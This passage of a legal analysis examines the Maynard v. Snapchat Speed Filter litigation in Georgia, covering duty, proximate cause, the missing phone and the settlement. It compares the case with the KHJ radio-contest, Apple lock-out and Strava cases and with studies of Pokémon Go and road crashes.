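The last part concerned wrongful use by a third party. Colvin admitted that no Georgia decision had directly settled the question. The closest was a 2007 case in which a man fired a paintball gun at someone's eye, believing that the safety catch was on. The court held that both the shooter and the manufacturer could be liable, since the plaintiff alleged that the gun had a defective "safe" indicator. The case only partly supports Colvin, because the indicator allegedly misled the shooter about the danger, while the Speed Filter showed McGee exactly how fast she was going.

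Under the resulting rule, a third party's intentional or wrongful misuse of a product does not automatically exempt the manufacturer from its duty. The manufacturer has no duty to design against bizarre misuse, because it could not reasonably have foreseen it. If the misuse was possible but very unlikely, the manufacturer may have had a duty but still acted reasonably in leaving the design unchanged.

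Colvin then asked whether Snap could have foreseen the risk that someone speeding with the filter open would injure another driver. The Maynards alleged that Snap knew people were making a game of reaching 100 mph and had purposely designed its products to encourage this. They also alleged that Snap knew of at least one earlier crash by a speeding Snapchat user and had warned people not to use the app while driving. These allegations were enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

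Her point about software updates may have the widest application. A carmaker learns how people drive a model mostly after selling it, and must then recall the cars to change them. Snap kept updating its app on users' phones, so the Maynards might be able to show that it released new versions after learning how people actually used the filter. Almost 21 months passed between the filter's launch and the crash, so even if Snap's designers had thought only of joggers in December 2013, the company had many later chances to reconsider. Colvin treated the updates as a way to prove what Snap could foresee when it made its design decisions. She did not hold that every update creates a new duty.

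She also rejected the idea that the Maynards wanted Snap to control McGee. They wanted a different design, which Snap could have provided without supervising anyone.

### The votes and the objections

Georgia opinions consist of numbered parts called divisions. Five justices agreed on duty, but three of them, Presiding Justice Boggs and Justices Warren and McMillian, declined to join Divisions 5 and 6. Two other justices dissented and two did not take part, so those divisions had only two votes and no majority. Colvin answered Snap's policy objections in those divisions, so her answers carry less authority than the rest of the opinion.

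In Division 5, Colvin considered Snap's argument that Georgia would become an outlier among the states. Snap cited decisions from elsewhere that found no duty, including one in Apple's favor over a driver's video call. Colvin replied that those courts had mostly been concerned with causation or the reasonableness of the design, both of which Georgia law considers after duty. For example, a fertilizer company would still not be liable for a terrorist's bomb if it could not have foreseen that someone would alter its product in that way.

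Snap and its supporters predicted that almost any product open to foreseeable misuse would lead to a jury trial, with "devastating" litigation costs and "limitless" liability. Colvin answered in Division 6 that judges could still end weak cases before trial, such as a claim that hollow-point bullets are defective because they expand as intended. If a case did succeed, apportionment would limit the company's liability to its own share of the fault.

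Warren agreed that the ruling did not greatly expand liability, but thought that Colvin "too easily casts aside the costs" of getting to a favorable result. A company might have to pay for years of discovery before winning on a fairly obvious argument about causation. Goldman went further, writing that early dismissal should now be impossible unless the plaintiff's lawyer was incompetent or overreaching badly. He is probably close to right about motions to dismiss in Georgia, where a judge must be certain that no provable facts could support the claim. Summary judgment is different because the plaintiff needs evidence by then.

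The Maynards' case supports Warren's concern about cost, since Snap was still defending it ten years after they sued. But deciding the legal questions first did not make this case cheap, because the parties spent six of those years, from January 2017 to January 2023, litigating dismissals that Snap had requested and appeals courts overturned.

Goldman also objected that the court treated the filter like garden shears or a Slip-n-Slide, although people use Snapchat to communicate. He thought liability for a tool that helps people speak raises First Amendment questions, which the court did not discuss. That omission is a real gap, but the burden on speech looks small on these facts. Without the filter, anyone could still have typed "107 mph" across a photo. The filter added proof that the number was true, which a driver could get only by going that fast.

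Justice Bethel, joined by Justice LaGrua, dissented on whether Snapchat owed a duty at all. He accepted most of what Colvin wrote about Georgia law but thought that a manufacturer has to anticipate only lawful uses of a lawful product. Nobody had alleged that the filter could have caused this kind of harm without a driver committing a crime. Warren found the argument "intuitively appealing" but said that no legal authority supported it.

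It would also have the odd effect of giving a company more protection the more reliably its feature led people to break the law. Bethel left open how to treat products made solely for crime, but a company can nearly always name a lawful use, and Snap could name several. Besides, whether a use is reasonably foreseeable depends on how people behave, and it is easy to foresee that drivers will speed.

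### McGee's driving as an intervening cause

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Court of Appeals to decide proximate cause. Snap argued that McGee's criminal driving was an intervening cause and that she alone was responsible for the result.

Under Georgia's test, a later act by someone else breaks the chain only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The defendant could not have foreseen it.
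2. The defendant's own conduct did not trigger it.
3. It was sufficient by itself to cause the injury.

Snap had a good case on the third condition, since driving at 107 mph is enough by itself to injure people. But the defense required all three. The Maynards could defeat the first condition by proving their allegation that Snap knew people were speeding for the filter, or the second by proving that the filter was McGee's reason for speeding. The alleged encouragement helped them on both conditions, because it made McGee's speeding easier to foresee and partly Snap's doing.

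A 1965 Georgia Supreme Court decision shows when the defense works. Service-station employees had made loud noises to attract customers, and a passing motorist then caused a collision. The court held that the noise was not a proximate cause, because a driver disregarding traffic laws is not a probable result of that sort of advertising. The noise might have distracted a motorist, but it didn't give anyone a reason to drive dangerously.

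Doyle, who had written the no-duty ruling, also wrote the Court of Appeals of Georgia's *Maynard et al. v. Snapchat, Inc* (2023), this time for a unanimous panel. She held on 25 January that a jury could find the filter to be a proximate cause. The complaint quoted McGee as saying "Let's see how fast we can go! I want to hit 100" while she accelerated. Doyle thought this pointed to an "explicit causal connection" between the filter and the driving. McGee's wrongful driving would not break the causal chain if Snap had reasonable grounds to expect such driving.

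McGee allegedly talked only about posting her speed, which also made the case simpler than *Lemmon*. The Wisconsin parents in *Lemmon* relied partly on the theory that users hoped for a secret trophy. The Maynards could argue that the filter itself was the temptation, without having to prove that anybody expected a prize.

### What Snap knew before September 2015

The Maynards still had to prove their allegations. To show foreseeability, they needed evidence of what Snap knew by 10 September 2015, before the fatal crashes in Philadelphia, Tampa and Wisconsin.

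The best source on who made the decisions is an order that Thacker issued on 17 July 2024. According to Manins, it relied on Snap's answers in discovery, which identified Evan Spiegel as one of two people still at the company who had conceived, proposed or approved the filter. He was also the only person Snap named as having approved its removal. Snap asked for limits on what the Maynards' lawyers could ask him. Thacker refused, except that Spiegel had to testify only about matters within his personal knowledge. The order shows that he was a well-placed witness, but it doesn't establish what he knew in 2015.

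The evidence about earlier crashes is harder to assess. The complaint that the Supreme Court considered mentioned at least one. The Maynards later cited 14 others, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution does not report how many came before theirs or how many involved the filter. A crash in which somebody was only typing a message on Snapchat would provide little evidence about whether the filter led people to speed.

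The radio host Kim Komando makes more specific claims in her column *Snapchat was warned for years its speed filter was dangerous* (2026). She writes that court records show users begging the company to remove the filter because it was killing people, employees describing it as a distracted-driving problem in 2015, and an investor asking whether Snap had reconsidered. The employees' description would be some of the strongest evidence in the case if it came before September, but the column gives no month. The column is also a second-hand account that gets McGee's age wrong, so it deserves less weight than the court orders and the newspaper's reporting. An employee could also have worried about distracted drivers without noticing that the filter rewarded speed.

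Snap itself supplied firmer evidence when it argued that McGee had ignored a pop-up telling her not to snap and drive. If so, Snap had realized before the crash that people might use the filter while driving. It could still say that it had not foreseen a contest to reach 100 mph, but such a contest is not much harder to foresee when the feature displays speed.

Komando also reports that Spiegel testified that Snap had been thoughtful about the design and had no regrets about the filter in this case.

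### The missing phone

The Maynards also had to prove that McGee was using the filter. Her phone was the obvious evidence, and 19 days after the crash they told her to preserve it. She later gave conflicting accounts of what happened to it. She said in one that she had used it for about eight months, then given it to her lawyer in 2016. The lawyer produced a phone in January 2024, but an expert found that it belonged to McGee's sister. McGee then said she had found seven more phones at home, and none was the right one.

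In October 2025, Thacker ordered her to pay the Maynards $109,612 for the time they had spent trying to get the phone. He also planned to tell the jury that she had deliberately failed to produce it and that it might have contained evidence of her using Snapchat around the time of the crash. He acknowledged that this instruction could also hurt Snap, but noted that the company "stands to benefit greatly" from the loss of the data.

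Snap had joined the Maynards in asking for McGee to be punished and had paid part of the cost of examining the sister's phone. Thacker set a further penalty of $28,581 for McGee to pay to Snap, then reduced it to zero because, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Snap and McGee had together successfully opposed the Maynards' request to inspect the phone in 2016. By McGee's own account, the phone still existed then, so Snap had helped prevent an inspection that might have settled whether she was using the filter.

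In WSB-TV's September 2026 report, Snap argued on this question that there was no evidence that McGee was using her phone at the moment of the crash, and that she was not using Snapchat "at or around the time of the collision". The first argument would not help Snap much. If McGee was not using her phone at the moment of impact, it was not distracting her then, but that would not explain why she was going 107 mph. In McCarty's account, she sped up to 113 mph for a snap, eased off, and hit Maynard before she had lost much speed. If that is true, the filter contributed to the crash even if she had already put the phone down.

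The broader statement is more serious because it contradicts McCarty. Only Snap still had data about her use of the app, so it was in a position to support the statement. Its engineers would probably have had to explain at trial whether its records would show that someone had opened the filter without sending a snap.

### A warning, a speed cap or removal

In August 2026 Thacker, who had dismissed the case nine years earlier, ruled that a jury should hear it, denying Snap's motion for summary judgment. The ruling is in one way more significant than the appeals, because a judge had now considered the evidence and still thought a jury had questions to decide, including whether the filter had influenced McGee and whether Snap could have foreseen the danger.

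If the jurors had found that it could, they would have had to judge the design by the risk-utility test. Colvin lists more than a dozen factors, and the table applies the most relevant ones to three designs that were available to Snap by 2015.

| Factor | Warning only | 35 mph cap | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Keeps every use | Keeps jogging, cycling and slow boats; loses trains and planes | Loses every use |
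| Likelihood of danger | Barely changes, since a faster drive still earns a better snap | Falls sharply, since 100 mph no longer appears | Falls furthest |
| Gravity of danger | Death or permanent injury | Much lower at the speeds that the filter still displays | None from this feature |
| Ability to avoid danger | Depends on the driver obeying; other road users never see the warning | Does not depend on the driver's choice to obey | Does not depend on the driver's choice to obey |
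| Cost and feasibility | A short pop-up | A limit on a number that the app already calculates | Deleting a feature |

The 35 mph cap is the best option. It would not make the filter safe in a car, because a driver would still be handling a phone and might still try for 35 mph on a street with a limit of 25. But a car at 35 mph has only about a ninth of the energy it has at 107 mph. Snap could also have kept the filter for air travel by allowing speeds above 200 mph, which no ordinary car can reach.

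Removing the filter would have been safer still, and the argument for doing so depends on the filter having had little value. Snap said in 2021 that hardly anyone used it, but it may have been more popular in 2015. Popularity helps Snap less than one might expect, because a filter with ten times as many users gives ten times as much enjoyment but probably also tempts about ten times as many drivers. The Maynards did not have to show that removal was the only reasonable choice. In their complaint, they faulted Snap for failing to "remove, abolish, restrict access to" the filter or otherwise deal with the danger, and a cap would have met that demand.

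Snap relied throughout on its warning, "Please, DO NOT Snap and drive", but this gave McGee no new information. Most people already know that driving at over 100 mph with a phone is dangerous, and the Court of Appeals of Georgia called it "patently dangerous" in its 2020 ruling for Snap. By McCarty's account, McGee was at that moment ignoring a pregnant passenger who was begging her to slow down. A warning that she may have seen once, when she first opened the filter, was unlikely to persuade her if the passenger could not.

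A warning also reaches only the user. Maynard never agreed to Snapchat's terms and could not act on its warning. Warnings are therefore a much weaker defense when a product endangers bystanders than when it endangers only the person who reads them.

The warning also helped the Maynards in court, because Colvin counted it among the facts suggesting that Snap could foresee the danger. Treating a warning as an admission of fault would be a bad rule, but Colvin used this one only to show what Snap had anticipated. Whether Snap did enough about the danger was a separate question for the jury. The trial court had at first held that McGee broke the causal chain by ignoring the warning and the terms of use. When the Court of Appeals of Georgia revived the case in 2023, it did not mention the warning.

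### Apportionment and the settlement

The warning might still have helped Snap when the jury divided the fault, by making McGee look more to blame. Under Georgia's apportionment statute, any fault on the plaintiff's part also reduces the award.

If the jury had valued the harm at $10 million and assigned 30% of the fault to Snap, 70% to McGee and none to Maynard, Snap would have owed $3 million and McGee $7 million. Snap would not have had to cover McGee's share if she could not pay, which was a real possibility because her insurer had filed for bankruptcy, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The Maynards might have been awarded $10 million and collected little more than $3 million.

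Colvin had apportionment in mind when she dismissed the fear of limitless liability. Goldman replied, correctly, that it comes only after a trial and that even a small share of a large award can be a great deal of money. Apportionment limits what a company pays for other people's fault, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the trial or the size of the award. It also makes the victim, rather than the company, bear the risk that the driver cannot pay. In a case like this one, with a wealthy company and a driver who had probably lost her insurance, the percentage assigned to the company would largely determine how much the victim received.

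That percentage was never determined. Thacker had scheduled the trial for June 2026 and then for 2 November. According to Komando, Snap settled on 20 October. Snap called the resolution "amicable" in a statement. Manins reports that the settlement covered all the claims in the case, including the six-figure sum that Thacker had ordered McGee to pay over the phone.

Michael Neff, the Maynards' lawyer, said that the couple felt their grievance had been heard even without a jury. He also said that lawyers around the country had told him the case was affecting their litigation against social media companies. Those lawyers can still cite the appeals courts' rulings on Section 230, duty and proximate cause, which the settlement did not undo, but the case produced no finding that Snap's design was unreasonable or that it made McGee speed.

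## Earlier driving cases about a radio contest and Apple's phones

In 1975 the Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had sent teenagers racing down a freeway. In December 2018 two appeals courts rejected claims that Apple should have designed the iPhone so that drivers could not use it. In the Georgia litigation, Snap relied on the Apple rulings. The radio case helps the plaintiffs because the station gave its listeners a reason to drive dangerously, whereas Apple only made it possible for drivers to distract themselves.

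### The contest on KHJ

In the summer of 1970, the rock station KHJ had 48% of the teenage radio audience in Los Angeles, and its nearest rival had 13%. To attract more of them, KHJ budgeted about $40,000 that July for a promotion called "The Super Summer Spectacular". On 16 July, a disc jockey known as "The Real Don Steele" drove around the area in a conspicuous red car while the station announced where he was going. The first listener to find him and meet a condition, such as answering a question, won a cash prize ($25 in one announcement) and a short interview on the air.

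Robert Sentner, 17, and Marsha Baime, 19, each drove to a theater in Canoga Park and found that somebody had already won. Each decided to follow Steele's car to the next stop. They competed to drive closest to him, reaching speeds of up to 80 mph, and heard the station announce that he was heading for Thousand Oaks with money to give away. When Steele left the freeway, one of them forced another car onto the center divider, where it overturned, killing the driver. Baime stopped to report the accident. Sentner paused to tell a police officer, then went after Steele again, found him and collected a prize.

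A jury awarded the dead man's wife and children $300,000 against Baime and KHJ's owner, RKO General. RKO appealed, arguing that it had owed the dead man no duty. Justice Mosk, writing for a unanimous court in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975), rejected that argument.

His main reason was foreseeability. It was the middle of summer, when teenagers were out of school and bored, and the station was offering money and "a small measure of momentary notoriety" to whoever responded fastest. Listeners who missed one prize would predictably race to the next. Steele had noticed cars following him between stops. The station later denied that it could foresee dangerous driving, but one of its announcements that day had told listeners, presumably as a joke, that Steele was on his way as "a warning so that you can get your kids out of the street".

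RKO pointed out that the contest had never led to an injury before. Mosk replied that this argument "confuses foreseeability with hindsight", since it would mean the first victim could never recover. The same reasoning would also have helped the Maynards, whose crash came before the other well-known crashes linked to the Speed Filter.

The listeners' age mattered because it made the racing easier to predict. Mosk did not create a special duty towards the young, and the man who died was not one of the listeners. But the station had aimed its promotion at teenagers, so it could not defend itself by assuming a cautious, middle-aged audience. Snap had the same difficulty because its users were mostly teenagers and young adults.

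RKO also relied on the rule that nobody has to control another person's conduct without a special relationship. The Court of Appeals of Georgia applied the same rule to Snap in 2020. Mosk held that the rule covers people who fail to prevent a danger, and that KHJ had created one. He cited a 1925 Utah case in which an ice cream company's employees threw candy from a parade float and children scrambling for it injured a spectator. The company was liable because it had set off the scramble. Sentner and Baime's negligent driving did not excuse RKO either, because their recklessness was the hazard that made the contest unreasonable.

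Mosk rejected the First Amendment defense in three sentences, writing that the amendment "does not sanction the infliction of physical injury merely because achieved by word". That is rather brief, because a station that truthfully reported a film star's whereabouts might set off the same rush, and most people would want to protect the report. But KHJ also set the rules of a race, and it could have changed them, for example by asking listeners to phone in, without giving up anything it wanted to say. Mosk made a similar point when he weighed the contest's risk against its usefulness, noting that a safer format could have entertained listeners and sold advertising just as well.

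RKO warned that stores would become liable for customers hurrying to a "while-they-last" sale, and athletic departments for fans rushing to buy scarce tickets. Mosk answered that haste in those cases is an incidental result of scarcity, while KHJ had set up a "competitive scramble" on public streets and kept urging people on by radio. That distinction is somewhat weak, because a store that offers ten televisions at half price has created the scarcity on purpose. A better one is that shoppers who want to be first can leave home earlier, while KHJ's contestants could not set off early for a stop the station had not yet announced. Apart from luck, their best chance of winning was to drive faster than everyone else.

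### Apple's unused lock-out

On Christmas Eve 2014, the Modisette family had stopped on a Texas highway because of police activity when Garrett Wilhelm drove into their car at highway speed. Five-year-old Moriah Modisette died, and her parents and sister suffered severe injuries. Wilhelm told police that he had been using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, and they found his iPhone 6 Plus at the scene with the app still running. This was much better evidence that the driver had been using the app than there was in any of the Speed Filter crashes.

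The other case also began in Texas. In April 2013, Ashley Kubiak looked down to read a text message on her iPhone 5, looked up too late, and hit a vehicle carrying two adults and a child. The adults died and the child became paraplegic. Kubiak was convicted of criminally negligent homicide.

Both groups of plaintiffs sued Apple for not installing a feature it had invented. In December 2008, Apple applied for a patent on a "lock-out" mechanism that would disable texting and other functions while someone was driving. It received the patent in April 2014, five months before it released the iPhone 6 Plus.

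The patent was good evidence that Apple knew about the danger and had thought of a safer design, and that warnings would not be enough. Apple had written that teenagers understood the danger of texting at the wheel, "but this is often not enough motivation to end the practice". However, a patent does not show that a feature works well. A phone moving at 60 mph may belong to a passenger or somebody on a bus, and a lock-out that cannot tell them from the driver would stop them from making video calls too. Snap's 35 mph cap also applied to passengers, but it took much less away from them.

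In *Modisette v. Apple Inc.* (2018), Justice Danner of the California Court of Appeal accepted that the harm was foreseeable. The Modisette family had cited federal figures showing that crashes involving drivers distracted by cell phones killed 455 people in the United States in 2013. The Maynards' complaint alleged that Snap knew of at least one other crash caused by a speeding driver who was using Snapchat. If foreseeability alone established a duty, Apple would have been in a worse position than Snap.

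But California judges may make an exception to the general duty of care when other considerations outweigh foreseeability, and Danner thought two did. One was the weak connection between the phone's design and the injury. Danner contrasted Apple with a police officer who had endangered a car's passengers by directing the driver to stop in the middle of a freeway, where another vehicle hit the car. Danner wrote that Apple had "simply made Wilhelm's use of the phone while driving possible", as the makers of maps, radios and hot coffee do, and that nothing it did had "induced Wilhelm's reckless driving".

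The other consideration was the burden on phone makers and the public. California let drivers use phones hands-free and operate a mounted phone with a single swipe or tap. A duty to lock drivers out might have prevented uses the legislature had chosen to allow.

The Modisettes tried to show that the phone itself tempted drivers, alleging that an iPhone rewards its user at unpredictable intervals, like a slot machine. Apple agreed that at this stage the court should assume smartphones were addictive. Danner was not persuaded, partly because the family had not alleged that Apple made its phone more addictive to drivers than other smartphones. That requirement is odd, since a dangerous design does not become safe because competitors share it. A stronger answer would have been that the alleged compulsion was to use the phone, and no reward depended on using it in a moving car.

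The claims that did not require a duty failed on proximate cause. Danner accepted that the crash would not have happened without Apple's design choice, but the same was true of the police activity that had stopped traffic. By 2017 Apple had introduced a "Do Not Disturb While Driving" setting, and the family asked to add it to their complaint. The California Court of Appeal refused because it had already assumed that Apple could have locked drivers out.

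Four days later the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled against Kubiak's victims. Their lawyers argued that an incoming text message triggers an "unconscious and automatic, neurobiological compulsion" to respond. Judge Higginson (2018), in *Meador v. Apple, Incorporated*, wrote that under Texas law a cause must be one that an ordinary person would hold responsible, and that no court in the country was known to have accepted this one. The lawyers compared the phone to a car seat without a belt. He replied that a user can make a phone safe by silencing it, an option the people in the other vehicle did not have.

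Higginson thought the closest comparison was the Texas rule that holds bars liable for some of the harm done by customers they served while drunk. But Texas judges and legislators had developed that rule together over many years, and he thought a federal court applying state law should not create an equivalent for phones. He decided only that Texas had not recognized this kind of cause, which leaves Texas free to recognize it later.

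In a footnote he admitted that it might be slow to do so. A national company sued outside its home state can usually move the case to federal court, where judges avoid novel theories of state law. State courts may therefore seldom consider those theories. The Maynards' case stayed in Georgia's courts, probably because they had also sued McGee. Federal courts generally cannot hear a state-law case when a plaintiff and a defendant are from the same state.

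### Inducing and permitting

A company induces dangerous conduct when it gives people a reason to engage in it, but only permits that conduct when its product lets them do it for their own reasons. In Georgia, *Modisette* was the main precedent Snap cited to argue that it owed the Maynards no duty. The Maynards had alleged that Snap induced reckless driving, and Colvin answered in a footnote that nobody had alleged this about Apple.

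The footnote is in Division 5 of the opinion, which did not win a majority, so it does not bind Georgia's courts. The majority based duty on foreseeability, which a plaintiff could prove with evidence of encouragement or in other ways, such as with crash statistics. The Modisettes might therefore well have established a duty in Georgia. But Colvin expected a claim like theirs to do little better in the end, because it could still fail on proximate cause.

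The distinction has better support in rulings on causation. Two weeks after Colvin's opinion, the trial judge in *Lemmon* distinguished the Apple cases in the same way. In 2023 a unanimous panel of the Court of Appeals of Georgia found an explicit connection between the filter and McGee's speeding. The distinction also makes most sense for causation, because evidence that a company gave the driver a reason to speed directly answers its claim that the driver alone chose to do so.

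### Cars, speedometers and navigation apps

Snap often compared its filter to cars that can exceed every speed limit. *Halbrook v. Honda Motor Co* (Judge Kelly, 1997), a Michigan case, involved such a vehicle. James Bondie, 26, was riding a Honda motorcycle at what the court assumed was about 80 mph in a 45 mph zone when Patricia Loder turned left across his path. Bondie and Loder's two children died. The Loders and Bondie's estate sued Honda, claiming that the motorcycle was too fast and that Honda had marketed its speed to young men.

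Kelly found that Honda could foresee speeding but had no duty to limit what its motorcycles could do. Limiting the motorcycle to 70 mph might not have saved anyone in this crash, and 70 mph in a 25 mph zone could be just as deadly. She preferred to leave speed limiters to the legislature. The plaintiffs had a better argument about the advertising, which may have tempted Bondie. But she called its claims about speed "mostly puffing" and found no evidence that they had caused the crash. She also noted that Michigan treats marketing to children differently, which suggests that a company could be liable for the same temptation if it targeted a younger audience, as KHJ did.

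Liability is easier to judge for a speedometer. In the Ceres Courier's *Why issue blame to websites for consequences of risky behavior*, a columnist recalls cycling down a mountain highway at 68 mph and asks whether a crash would have justified suing the speedometer's maker. It would not have, because drivers need a speedometer to obey the limit and it offers no prize for a high reading. A device that stored the rider's top speed would be slightly more of a temptation to speed, and one that sent it to the rider's friends would work like the Speed Filter.

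Navigation apps are a less clear case. An app that shows a side road saving six minutes gives the driver information about a route. But its estimated arrival time also gets earlier when the driver speeds, since a 20-mile trip takes 20 minutes at 60 mph and 15 minutes at 80. The driver would save those five minutes without the app, so the display mostly reports a benefit that already existed. If the app congratulated drivers for beating its estimate, it would add a new reward whose purpose its maker would struggle to explain.

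### A leaderboard for descents

Strava, a fitness app that records rides by GPS, has faced a lawsuit of this kind. Users can mark a stretch of road as a "segment", and the fastest rider tops its leaderboard (BikeRadar, *Family sues Strava for cycling death*). *Road Rights*, by the lawyer Mionske (2012), reports that Kim Flint held a record in the hills near Berkeley, California, until Strava notified him that somebody had beaten it. He tried to win it back. He was riding downhill at least 10 mph over the speed limit when he braked to avoid a car, flipped over and died.

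Flint's parents sued Strava in June 2012, two years after the crash. Strava countersued, arguing that Flint had accepted terms protecting it from such claims (BikeRadar, *Strava countersues in rider death case*, 2012). The court ruled for Strava because Flint had "impliedly assumed the risks of bicycling" (quoted in Recreation Law, *Strava wins lawsuit claim it was responsible for cyclist death*, 2013).

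That reason does not depend on whether Strava encouraged him, and it would not defeat a bystander's claim. In 2012 prosecutors in San Francisco charged another cyclist over the death of a pedestrian, Sutchi Hui. The cyclist had allegedly been trying to beat his own best time on Strava. Hui was a bystander who had not assumed the risks of a bicycle race, just as Wentworth Maynard had not agreed to Snapchat's terms.

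The descent leaderboard is the closest of the four examples to KHJ's contest. Only one rider can be at the top, and a notice that someone has taken the record works much like an announcement of Steele's next stop. A leaderboard for climbs uses the same software but is far less dangerous, because it mainly rewards effort and people ride uphill slowly. Strava now treats the two differently. It said in a statement carried by road.cc that it gives no achievements for downhill or hazardous segments and hides the leaderboards of hazardous ones by default. MBR's *Descents more than -.25% grade will no longer show up* reports that Strava has also removed descents from the live alerts riders see on the road, even those with a slope of barely a quarter of one percent. These changes kept most of what riders enjoyed, so a safer design was feasible. A plaintiff might still have trouble with Section 230,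 because a leaderboard consists largely of other riders' times.

### How much encouragement is enough

Mionske thought Strava encourages people to beat records "a bit," but he doubted that this made it a race promoter, since friends encourage each other too. The same doubt applies widely, because almost every enjoyable product encourages its own use and some people will use it while driving. The word "permit" also doesn't fully describe the Apple cases, because a phone that chimes on a highway prompts the driver to look at it, which is roughly what Kubiak's victims argued. If a chime only permits distraction and a trophy induces speeding, it is hard to classify a notification that a friend is waiting for a reply. Judges could use "permit" and "induce" to label results they had reached for other reasons.

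Courts can draw the distinction more clearly by asking whether the user could have had the whole reward without taking the risk. Kubiak could have parked and read the same message, while McGee had to be traveling at 100 mph to post a snap showing that speed. A driver gets nothing extra for responding to a notification at 70 mph, but a chime at the wrong moment is still dangerous, and a court can consider that danger.

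Fast cars do not fit this test well, because a driver can't get the thrill of going 120 mph without driving that fast. Courts protect carmakers mainly because engine power has ordinary uses and no single speed limiter suits every street. A maker should therefore be liable for a feature that rewards danger only if it could have removed the reward at a reasonable cost, as Snap easily could have.

Negligence law can also account for weak encouragement without requiring a judge to deny that it existed. The weaker the encouragement, the harder it is to prove that it changed what the driver did, and the smaller the company's share of the fault should be.

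A company can sometimes measure whether a feature encourages dangerous behavior. If drivers had used the Speed Filter only to record speeds they would have reached anyway, the number of snaps should have fallen smoothly as speed rose. A cluster of snaps just above 100 mph would suggest that people were trying to reach 100. This would not be conclusive, since some users might have saved a snap only once they had passed 100. Snap could have checked for such a cluster if it kept the speeds that its app printed.

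## Pokémon Go and the measured effect of a game on road crashes

Snap's records might show that users were trying to reach 100 mph, but not how many crashes this caused. Two economists at Purdue University made such an estimate for the mobile game Pokémon Go, attributing 134 extra crashes in one Indiana county to people playing while driving in the 148 days after the game's launch.

### Why people played while driving

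Niantic launched Pokémon Go in the United States on 6 July 2016, and people around the world downloaded it more than 100 million times within a month. Virtual creatures appear on a map of the player's real surroundings, and the player catches them by throwing virtual "Poké Balls". Creatures often escape, so players run out of balls. They can buy more anywhere but can get them free only at PokéStops, which are real places such as churches, parks and cemeteries.

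To collect the free balls, a player has to come within about 50 meters of a PokéStop, tap its icon and swipe the screen. A driver going 30 mph is in range for about seven seconds, which is long enough only if the driver is looking at the phone. A driver who hasn't opened the app has to start opening it more than 400 meters before the stop.

Players can get all of these rewards on foot, unlike a snap that shows 100 mph. But a driver at 30 mph covers about ten times as much ground in an hour as a walker. The game therefore gave people a reason to play while driving, but not to speed, since a faster driver has less time to swipe.

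San Diego State University's *Gotta Crash Em All?* (2016) describes research in which 18% of sampled tweets indicated that a driver was playing. The Japan Times (2016) reported in August that police in Japan had linked 79 traffic accidents to the game in its first month there. Counts like this include drivers who might have crashed anyway while looking at something else, and they miss drivers who hide what they were doing. In Japan's first fatal case, the driver initially told investigators that he had been looking at the clock on his phone.

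### The comparison in Tippecanoe County

*Death by Pokémon GO*, by Faccio and McConnell, avoided both problems because its method did not require knowing what any particular driver was doing. Faccio and McConnell used police reports from Tippecanoe County, Indiana, to map 11,355 crashes between March 2015 and November 2016 to 4,708 locations, 930 of which were within 100 meters of a PokéStop. If people were crashing because they played while driving, crashes should have increased more at those 930 locations than elsewhere.

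Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and the paper's figures for street intersections illustrate it. Near PokéStops, the daily number of crashes per 1,000 intersections rose from 5.99 before the launch to 7.67 after it, an increase of 1.68. At other intersections it rose by only 0.14, which presumably reflects weather, traffic and whatever else affected the whole county. Subtracting the second increase from the first leaves about 1.54 extra crashes a day per 1,000 intersections near PokéStops.

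For their main estimate, Faccio and McConnell used the 4,708 crash locations. They adjusted for each location's usual number of crashes, for conditions on each date and for Purdue's vacations, when the student population changes. They found 0.00097 extra crashes per location per day near PokéStops:

0.00097 × 930 locations × 148 days ≈ 134 crashes

That is 47% of the county's total increase in crashes. Chance is a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.001), but the p-value implies a wide 95% range of roughly 60 to 210 crashes.

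The details are consistent with drivers playing the game. The effect was strongest within 50 meters of a PokéStop and shrank steadily as the radius widened to 500 meters. It also shrank over the following months as people lost interest in the game. Before the launch, the gap in crashes between locations near PokéStops and other locations had shown no trend.

The main rival explanation is that players drove to PokéStops and parked before playing, so crashes rose because of the added traffic rather than phone use at the wheel. To test this, Faccio and McConnell compared PokéStops with the game's "gyms", where players' creatures fight. Gyms also attract players, but a fight takes several minutes and the player has to stay nearby, so finishing one while driving past is nearly impossible. Crashes increased significantly more near PokéStops than near gyms.

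The gym check is imperfect because only 123 locations were near a gym but not a PokéStop, and players may have made more trips to PokéStops than to gyms. But extra traffic heading for a PokéStop should also cause crashes on the surrounding streets, and adjusting for crashes there left the estimate unchanged. Excluding crashes in which the driver at fault had passengers still left about 120 of the 134 extra crashes, so passengers playing the game can't explain most of the increase.

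Faccio and McConnell recount an earlier natural experiment in California between 2002 and 2005. Mobile calls were much cheaper after 9 p.m., and drivers made more of them then but did not crash more. The calls may have replaced other distractions. Crashes near PokéStops did rise, so Pokémon Go did more than replace texting.

### Injuries, deaths and the national figure

The estimates become weaker as the harm becomes more serious. Faccio and McConnell attributed 31 injuries and two deaths to the game. The injury estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.106). The death estimate passes, but their averages imply that only about four people died in all the mapped crashes after the launch, so one or two accidents could have changed that estimate completely.

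Faccio and McConnell estimated the cost to the county at between $5.2 million and $25.5 million. The two deaths account for most of this, $3.8 million of the lower figure and $20.7 million of the higher one. In the version published in the *Journal of Risk and Insurance*, Faccio and McConnell (2020) revised the totals slightly, to 136 crashes and 33 injuries, and kept the two deaths. They also gave a lower bound of $1.71 million for the cost, based on insurance payouts.

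The working paper scaled the county's result up to the whole country and estimated 145,632 extra crashes, 256 deaths and a cost of $2.0 billion to $7.3 billion. It called this estimate "speculative", partly because Indiana allowed drivers to play phone games and some states did not. A county with a 40,000-student university probably also had more players than most.

The figure of 256 deaths is also questionable because it comes from multiplying the extra crashes by the average number of deaths per crash, not from scaling up the two local deaths. Scaling those up as the crashes were would give more than 2,100 deaths in 148 days. The paper reports that fatal crashes in the United States rose by 2,273 in the whole of 2016, and the game came out only halfway through that year. One game is unlikely to have caused nearly all of that increase. The estimate of extra crashes is therefore good evidence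 that the game was dangerous to play while driving, but the estimate of deaths is not reliable enough to scale up.

### Evidence from Japan and from album releases

Ono, Ono and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Pokémon GO on incidence of fatal traffic injuries*, studied the 886 fatal traffic injuries recorded in Japan between June and August 2016. The game came out there on 22 July. They estimated a change of 0.017 deaths per million people, with a 95% interval from −0.036 to 0.071, and concluded that the game's effect on deaths may be negligible.

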